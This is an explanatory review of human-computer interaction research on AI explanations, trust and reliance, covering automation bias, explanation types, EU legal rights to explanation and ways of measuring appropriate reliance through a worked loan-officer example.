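# Explainability, trust and reliance in AI systems: what human-computer interaction research has found and what it has left out

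## What are explanation, trust and reliance, and what can a designer change?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. One branch deals with AI systems that advise a person or act for one, such as a program that scores loan applications, a chatbot that answers medical questions, or a tool that writes code. These systems are often right but sometimes wrong, and the user can rarely tell which from the answer alone. In this research, an explanation is information about why a system produced an output. Trust is a user's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of adopting the system's output or handing the task over to it.

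These questions are older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) discussed a paradox noted by earlier engineers, that even a highly automated electric power network needs people to supervise, adjust and maintain it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research from the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose advice users tended to follow even when it was clearly wrong, through work on cockpits, control rooms and robots, to a steep rise in interest between 2012 and 2022. By then many of the systems were classifiers, which learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Much of the experimental evidence comes from that period, as Liao points out in a 2025 talk, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models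 behind chatbots, came next. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes researchers applying the same ideas to LLMs that support legal and medical decisions, and cites 2026 work on AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf.

### How trust and reliance come apart

A person can distrust a tool and still rely on it. A loan officer, for example, may think little of her bank's scoring tool because she has seen it reject customers she knows to be sound. She may follow its scores anyway, because the bank gives her nothing else to go on and nobody will blame her for a refusal that the tool recommended. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge in the same position with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

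Conversely, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. This example comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the 2004 review that gave the field its working definitions. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. People's beliefs about a system shape their attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the effort of setting the system up all affect the later steps.

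Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. This fits a simple model that Liao presents, in which people rely on an AI when they think it is more likely to be right than they are. People can misjudge either the AI's accuracy or their own. A designer therefore cannot tell from trust alone whether people will rely on a system.

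Other researchers define trust differently. In management research, Mayer and colleagues defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Wickens, also in 1995, defined a pilot's trust as both believing that the automation will work and behaving as if it will. Eckhardt and colleagues note that many philosophers deny that anyone can trust an inanimate object. Lee and See have a practical reason for defining trust as an attitude, and it is a good one for experiments. If "trust" includes the act of relying on a machine, a researcher cannot tell an operator who trusts the machine from one who is too busy to check it.

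### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 article on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefit to the mills.

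False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If one flight in a thousand has an engine fire, and a detector catches every fire but also goes off on 1% of the flights without one, crews will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. A pilot who learns to ignore that detector is right that most of its alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

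Research on AI advice mostly uses the terms overreliance and underreliance for misuse and disuse, and ties them to single outputs. For the loan officer there are four possibilities:

| | Officer follows the tool | Officer rejects the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Tool is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or even when their other instruments contradict it.

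Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In simulated flights, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenter told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

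They did this even though they underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overrely on machines because they overrate them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it, so removing it would have prevented errors of one kind but added a larger number of another.

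Automation bias also occurs outside studies of students working at a screen for course credit. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found it in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to AI systems and describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

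### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

A single overall level of trust is not enough, though. Suppose the loan tool is excellent on salaried applicants and poor on the self-employed. If an officer trusts it almost equally for both groups, her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that big differences in capability produce small differences in trust. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is. An officer may trust the tool's fraud check and doubt its income estimate, or she may not distinguish between them. She may notice that the scores have got worse since a recession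 began, or she may keep trusting the tool as much as she did two years ago.

Lee and See grouped the bases of trust identified in fourteen earlier works under three headings. Performance is what the system does, above all its record. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The loan officer could look at how past scores turned out, at what goes into a score, or at whether the bank built the tool for small personal loans and now uses it for mortgages. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

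They don't have to develop in a fixed order. In one experiment, operators read a description of what an automatic controller was for and started out with faith in it, before they had seen how it performed. Experience then changes trust slowly. Trust falls after a fault and takes time to recover, and a small fault with unpredictable results can damage it more than a large but constant error, because operators learn to work around the constant one. A model with this kind of inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. People who distrust a system also stop using it, and then see too little of it to find out that it has improved.

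Trust can also rest on features unrelated to capability. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. An explanation may likewise make a system seem competent regardless of how capable it is.

### The advice-taking experiment

Many experiments on AI advice borrow a set-up from psychology called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. For example, a participant reads a loan application and records a decision. The screen then shows the AI's recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the participant makes a final decision. The researcher uses past cases with known outcomes, so they can check whether the first decision, the AI's recommendation and the final decision were each right.

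Other experiments leave out the first decision and show the advice together with the case. This is simpler, but if the officer refuses and the tool's advice was also to refuse, researchers can't tell whether she relied on it or would have refused anyway. Eckhardt and colleagues explain that recording a first decision allows a narrower definition of overreliance, in which the person was right, saw wrong advice and switched. However, committing to an answer beforehand may itself change how people treat the advice.

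Both versions need a right answer, and Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions have none. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The advice was correct and the hiker's trust in it was well placed, but the hiker needed help deciding which goals mattered and whether to go on at all. Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful where the options and outcomes are clear. Loan repayment comes fairly close to that, which is one reason such tasks suit experimenters.

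LLMs fit less well. Liao's example is a job applicant who has an LLM write a cover letter. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be true, and rival applicants want the contest to be fair. The applicant may also take two sentences, rewrite a third and drop the rest, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they followed the LLM's advice.

### The main kinds of explanation

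Suppose that the tool recommends refusing a loan of 10,000 euros. It could explain this to the officer in several ways.

- Feature attribution shows how much each part of the input counted: the two missed payments weighed heavily against the applicant, and the steady income weighed a little in favour.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result: the tool would have recommended approval for a loan of 7,000 euros.
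- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases: here are five earlier applicants with much the same record, three of whom did not repay.
- Written reasons put the case in ordinary sentences: "The income is steady, but the recent missed payments suggest that the applicant is already under strain."

An applicant can use the counterfactual to decide what to do next, and an officer can use the attribution to find a factor she disputes, such as missed payments that she knows were a bank error. None of these explanations directly shows whether the recommendation is right. In Lee and See's terms, they mostly concern process, while a figure for the tool's past accuracy concerns performance.

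### What a designer can change

Designers can put more than explanations on the screen. Mehrotra and colleagues list other options that researchers have tried, including confidence scores, warning signals and statements of uncertainty. Lee and See also suggest showing the system's past performance in different situations and a plain description of its purpose.

A designer can also choose whether the same recommendation appears with the application, after the officer has made up her own mind, or only when she asks for it. Another option is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, such as typing in their own answer. Researchers tried a related approach in older work on automation. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, the system handed one monitoring task back to the participants for ten minutes, and they were then much better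 at noticing when the automation failed.

Finally, a designer can decide what the user may change or undo. The loan officer might be able to correct a wrong income figure and see a new score, or to override the result. Someone using an AI agent might be able to set a spending limit, stop the agent partway through a task or reverse a purchase.

These changes need testing, because sensible ideas can fail. In a second experiment, Skitka found that neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the automated aid nor adding a second crew member made a difference. Participants who were told beforehand about omission and commission errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall.

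Here HCI departs from the view that explainability is a property of a model. On that view, a short list of rules is explainable and a huge neural network is not, and a researcher can check whether an attribution matches the model's computation without involving users. Such checks are useful, since a false explanation doesn't help anyone, but they don't show whether the officer, with a queue of files and four minutes for each, will catch more of the tool's mistakes. Eckhardt and colleagues stress that the same design can produce different results with different users and in different settings. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose abilities people can judge. Good performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, and in some settings, they suggest, a simpler and less capable system may be the better choice.

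## Who needs an explanation, and of what?

Suppose a loan tool recommends refusing an application, and the screen shows that missed payments counted most. The loan officer wants to know whether the tool allowed for the applicant's new job. The applicant wants to know what would get the loan approved. The explanation may be accurate and still not help either of them. HCI researchers therefore start from the person's question and treat an explanation as an answer to it.

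This view comes largely from philosophy and psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

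### What people expect from an explanation

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't name the alternative. Miller calls such questions contrastive, and illustrates them with an imaginary program that identifies small animals in images. If a user asks why it labelled an image "beetle" and not "spider", a good answer is that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. If the user asks why it didn't choose "fly", the number of legs doesn't help, because flies also have six. In Miller's simplified scheme, the answer is then that beetles have two eyes and flies have five. The program did the same calculation both times, but the two questions need different answers, so a fixed list of the features that counted most may answer one question and not the other.

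Explanations are also selected. A loan refusal has many causes, and people expect to hear one or two of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "most applicants like you don't repay" is a poor explanation unless it comes with a reason why they don't. Finally, explanations are social. The explainer takes into account what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask a follow-up question or argue.

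All this describes how people explain things to each other. Miller cites an argument that people will expect the same from machines, because they credit machines with human traits. That is plausible, but an explanation that feels natural won't necessarily help anyone catch a mistake. In particular, an explainer may leave out the cause that matters. Miller notes that cognitive biases affect which causes people select.

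### Nine kinds of question

Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned the idea into a tool for designers, a question bank with nine categories. To build it, they worked out which questions existing explanation methods could answer, then asked 20 design practitioners at IBM what the users of their products wanted to know. The table below applies the categories to the loan tool. Its last column draws on a guide in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021).

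| Category | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where did the past loans come from, and who is missing? | A description of the training data and its gaps |
| Output | What does this score mean, and what should I do with it? | A statement of the tool's scope and intended use |
| Performance | What kind of mistakes does it make? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty for each case, known weaknesses |
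| How | What is the overall logic? | The main rules or the most important features |
| Why | Why did it recommend refusing her? | The features that counted most, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why didn't it recommend approval? | What stood in the way, or typical approved cases |
| What if | What if she earned 500 euros more a month? | A form in which the user can change the inputs |
| How to be that | What would have to change for her to be approved? | A counterfactual explanation |
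| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall? | The range of values that leaves the result the same |

The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" as the top questions, and said that users asked them mostly after a surprise. The available methods were better at answering "why" than "why not". One practitioner had tried LIME, a well-known feature attribution method, on a tool that predicts sales. It could show that a pair of trousers would sell badly because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better.

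Performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The practitioners doubted that lay users could make sense of an accuracy figure, or would act differently if it changed by a few points. This only partly conflicts with Lee and See's advice to show users how the system has performed, because the practitioners objected mainly to bare numbers. They thought users needed to know whether the tool was good enough for a particular job, which a percentage doesn't show. "What if" questions also ranked low, perhaps because few products could answer them and users had not learned to ask them.

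Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted the nine categories. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what experiences other people have had with it. Designers at one company reported these questions, rather than users themselves, so the question bank works better as a checklist for interviewing users than as a measure of what they want.

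### One model, four people

Liao and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which a team designing a tool to predict unplanned hospital admissions asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know from it. The team collected 54 questions. One participant asked what a patient's main risk factors were, whether a change in care would reduce the risk, and what had happened to similar patients. She also wanted to know who was in the training data, so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience instead.

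A developer looking at the same model instead needs to find out where it goes wrong across cases and whether the data are at fault. For this, explanations of single cases are useful mainly as clues. Needs also vary among developers. Hohman and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, found that data scientists interpret models for different reasons and balance simplicity against completeness depending on their audience.

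A loan applicant is interested in the model only as it affects her own case. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether its information about her was right, and what she can do now. Hearing that the tool would have recommended approval if she were ten years younger doesn't help her, though it would be very interesting to an auditor. The auditor needs to look at thousands of decisions, because each explanation can seem reasonable by itself while the model treats one group worse than another. The auditor also has to ask how the bank sampled its data and whether the sampling followed the rules.

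### Data scientists who misread their tools

Developers ought to be the easiest group to serve, since many explanation methods were made for them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well two popular tools worked for data scientists. One tool builds generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show exactly what each input does. The other, SHAP, uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an opaque model's prediction among the inputs.

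The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they faced at work. They then built versions of these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. As a result, the model's predictions spiked at 38. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with one of the tools, and answered questions that pointed them towards each problem.

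The eleven participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four noticed the problem with age. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

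The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant, and around half did not understand them at all.

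The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show that the tools did any harm. It does show that technical training is not enough to make an explanation work as intended. People using GAMs read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and with less mental effort. More experienced participants also read the charts better, and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

### What happened to the last person who used it

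Sometimes the explanation a user needs lies outside the model. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed social transparency, which means showing users who previously did what with the system, when, and why. For example, a loan officer might see that two colleagues overruled the tool for seasonal workers, that both loans were repaid, and that one colleague left a note saying the tool misreads winter income.

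The researchers tried the idea in interviews with 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Each played a salesperson pricing software for a client. The AI recommended $100 and showed which factors it had weighed. The participant named a price, then saw how three colleagues had dealt with earlier recommendations, whether they made the sale, and what they wrote about it. One colleague, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer. After this, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence in the decision rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

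Participants said they had learned things they could not have learned from a model, such as how much the company valued its relationship with a client. Some said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. But the scenario had no correct price, and Ehsan and colleagues did not design it as a quantitative test, so the participants may have made better decisions or may have copied a director. The researchers warn that people tend to follow the crowd and defer to authority. One participant also worried that some employers would use the records for surveillance. In lending, records of past outcomes would also omit every wrongful refusal, because an applicant who never gets a loan has no chance to repay it.

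Social transparency, however, doesn't require access to the model's workings. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) presents this as an advantage in the era of LLMs, since an organisation can add social transparency to a system it cannot inspect.

### What EU law gives the person refused

The applicant usually sees neither the tool nor the colleagues' notes, and what she can find out depends partly on the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient.

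The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the personal data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

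This right covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. It can still apply when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further, because it also applies where a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. Someone seriously and adversely affected by the decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, through the rules on medical devices, so Article 86 often will not cover patients. The article also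 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Under the Act as passed, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on Annex III systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal would delay the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86, which would make it uncertain what an applicant could demand under Article 86 in the meantime. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable, so it is safer for her to use.

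### Have the methods outrun their foundations?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without first settling what a method is supposed to explain, to whom, and how anyone could tell that it had failed. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve; user studies were just as rare. These figures are approximate because an LLM classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers.

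They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Just over half of all respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 44% didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Researchers have tests of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model does. But these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. A faithful explanation can also be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map on a mammogram that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist has already found, but gives no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

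Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for research on model internals that aims mainly at a scientific understanding of neural networks. This is reasonable, since those researchers don't promise to help a radiologist or a loan officer, but it weakens the count. Among the 617 papers, 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and 31% with the concepts that a network represents. Some of the new methods in that 77% must therefore belong to work that they don't mean to criticise. The exception doesn't cover researchers who claim that their findings let someone control a model, and on this point Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which one popular technique did worse than simpler ones.

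Method developers can reasonably reply that machine learning has usually advanced this way. Engineers found neural networks that worked long before anyone had a theory of why. Developers can also point out that three-quarters of the survey's respondents found explanation methods at least moderately helpful. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a blog post about the paper, mentions a study that used such methods to improve the manufacture of solar cells.

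Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that the builders of neural networks could see their predictions getting more accurate, whereas explainability has no comparable sign of progress. Users' enthusiasm can't serve as one, because Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident about charts they had misread. Their answer seems right for the field as a whole, but a developer doesn't need to wait for the field to agree on a definition of explainability. Kaur and colleagues showed without one that people read one tool's charts more accurately than the other's. They could do this because they had chosen a particular group of users and asked them questions with known answers.

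## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways, and the same behaviour can look like overreliance by one method and underreliance by another.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications and predicts whether each applicant repaid the loan. For each application, she answers alone, sees the tool's answer, and then gives a final answer. Her initial answer and the tool's are both right in 50 cases. Only the tool is right in 30, only the officer in 10, and neither in the last 10. The officer alone scores 60 and the tool alone scores 80. If she always chose the right answer when the two differed, she would score 90.

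When the tool agrees with her, she keeps her answer. In the 30 cases where only the tool is right, she switches to its answer 21 times. In the 10 where only she is right, she keeps her own answer 4 times. Including the 50 cases where both are right, her final score is 50 + 21 + 4 = 75. The tool has raised her score from 60, but she would have scored 80 by accepting everything it recommended.

### Three ways to count

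The simplest method compares the officer's final answers with the tool's. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this the traditional view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The tool was wrong in 20 cases and she ended up agreeing with it in 16 of them, so by this measure her overreliance is 80%. It was right in 80 cases and she ended up disagreeing in 9, so her underreliance is about 11%.

However, she had already got 10 of those 16 cases wrong before she saw the tool's answer, which matched her own. The match may have reassured her, but nobody can tell from her answers, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice are the same. Wrong advice led her to abandon a right answer in only the other 6 cases.

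Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore look only at disagreements and give two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. The officer's is 21/30, or 0.70. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Hers is 4/10, or 0.40. On this appropriateness view, someone who always chose correctly would score 1 on both.

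Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, measure how strongly AI influences people and whether that influence helps or harms their decisions. They call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation, and illustrate their measures with four medical case studies. In a 2026 follow-up, *Under what influence*, Cabitza reports that AI influenced decisions about X-rays the most, while people making decisions about MRI scans tended strongly to keep their first answer. Scores based on agreement had not shown such differences.

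The table sorts the officer's 100 cases using the labels that Raees and Papangelis give for each view.

| Officer's first answer | Tool | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
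| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the dominance column, "over-reliance" means replacing one's own answer with the AI's, so it can be beneficial. Elsewhere the word always refers to a mistake.

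Even researchers who agree on what counts as overreliance may divide by different totals. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of right answers that people gave up because of the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. The officer's overreliance is then 6 out of 40, or 15%, and her underreliance is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. Her main fault is now following the tool too little, although her behaviour hasn't changed. Readers therefore can't compare percentages from two studies without checking what each divided by.

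### Why a single score can mislead

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that some researchers add the two halves of appropriate reliance together, some take their ratio, some report them separately, and some treat them as two dimensions. In a yes-or-no task, adding up all the appropriate cases just gives the final accuracy. The officer accepted right advice 71 times and rejected wrong advice 4 times, which makes 75 again.

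Such a score can rise without any improvement in judgement. If the officer accepted every recommendation, her total would rise from 75 to 80, but her relative self-reliance would fall from 0.40 to zero. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

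The two relative scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the important features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects was very uncertain, but reporting only one score would have been misleading.

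*Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The measure d' shows how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. The measure c shows the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and is negative for people who tend to accept it. In her 40 disagreements with the tool, the officer accepted right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. That gives a d' of about 0.27, where zero would mean she can't tell the difference at all, and a c of about −0.39. So she leans towards accepting advice and is poor at judging it. Someone like her gets better results by accepting more advice if the AI is more accurate than she is.

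### What a study loses without a first answer

If the officer had seen the tool's answer from the start, a researcher would still know that she agreed with 16 of its 20 mistakes. But the researcher could not separate the 6 cases where she gave up a right answer from the 10 where she would have been wrong anyway, or calculate either relative score. Testing a second group without the tool would show that people score about 60 alone. The researcher could then estimate how much the tool helps on average, but could not tell which of a particular person's answers it changed.

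Studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance now normally ask participants for a first answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, and 20 asked for a first answer in at least part of the experiment. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The next table shows how many studies used each common measure and what the officer would score on it.

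| Measure | What it counts | Officer's score | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers | 75/100 | 16 |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice that the person ends up agreeing with | 16/20 | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer when only the AI is right | 21/30 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept when only the person is right | 4/10 | 9 |
| Underreliance | Right advice that the person ends up rejecting | 9/80 | 8 |
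| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | 87/100 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 27/40 | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement | 25/40 | 5 |

The agreement and switch fractions do not depend on whether the advice was right, so they measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that used only such measures or plain accuracy, so the 22 studies they reviewed are probably more careful than the field as a whole. Even these studies measured overreliance more often than underreliance. A study that measures only overreliance may recommend a design that just makes people more suspicious of all the AI's advice.

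All these measures assume that the person either takes the advice or doesn't. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues define as how far the person moved from their first estimate, divided by how far the advice was from it. If the officer first puts the risk of default at 20%, the tool says 40% and she settles on 35%, she has moved 15 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) Reliance is even harder to measure for free text, such as a cover letter.

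### Why trust questionnaires don't replace behaviour

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants for ratings, such as how confident they felt or how much they trusted the system. Ratings are a sensible measure of attitudes but a poor measure of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher scores on a standard trust scale were more likely to follow the AI's advice, but the correlation was only 0.425, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trying to raise trust scores might therefore discourage the checking that exposes mistakes.

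A user who trusts the tool completely will accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that the trust was deserved or the reliance appropriate.

To show that, a researcher has to compare trust with what the system can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, included a study in their survey only if it made this comparison. They left out studies that found only that people trusted a system more after seeing an explanation, because the extra trust might have been a mistake. Ninety-six studies met their conditions, and they concluded that the way researchers had measured calibration often limited what the results could mean. Benk and Sokol add that researchers use much the same evidence for both concepts. For example, how often people agree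 with an AI can be a measure of calibrated trust in one paper and of appropriate reliance in another.

### When following the AI is a good bet

So far, each measure has judged the officer's choices by how they turned out. She didn't know the outcomes when she chose. In the 2025 talk on reliance, Liao treats a decision like the officer's as a bet. Let Pm be the chance, in her opinion, that the model is right, and Ph the chance that she is. Let R be the reward for a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. She will rely on the tool if

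Pm·R − (1 − Pm)·L > Ph·R − (1 − Ph)·L

If the reward and the loss are the same whether she uses her own answer or the tool's, they don't affect her choice, and she follows the tool whenever Pm is greater than Ph. Raising the stakes then makes no difference unless it leads her to check more carefully and change her estimates.

But the losses often differ. Suppose she thinks the tool is right 70% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. She gains 1 from a right answer. She loses 1 from a wrong answer if she followed the tool, but 2 if she overruled it, because her manager will then blame her. On average, following the tool is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and overruling it is worth 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. She therefore follows a tool that she considers less accurate than herself, and explaining the tool's reasoning won't remove the cause, which is the blame she expects for overruling it.

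Liao uses the model to distinguish the causes of inappropriate reliance. A person's knowledge of AI affects their initial Pm, and information on the screen changes it, though people under time pressure may not take that information in. Self-confidence affects Ph. Ph can also change during the interaction, because an AI's errors and uncertainty can affect how people see their own ability, but researchers often overlook this.

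In this model, a reasonable decision to follow the tool can also turn out to be wrong. The tool is right in 30 of the officer's 40 disagreements with it. If she knew this but could not tell those 30 cases from the other 10, she should follow the tool every time. She would score 80, the best possible result in her position. But she would also accept all 20 of the tool's mistakes, so the traditional measure would put her overreliance at 100%.

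### Following too often, or in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as how often the person sides with the AI when the two disagree, which is 27 times out of 40 for the officer. They then calculate how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information.

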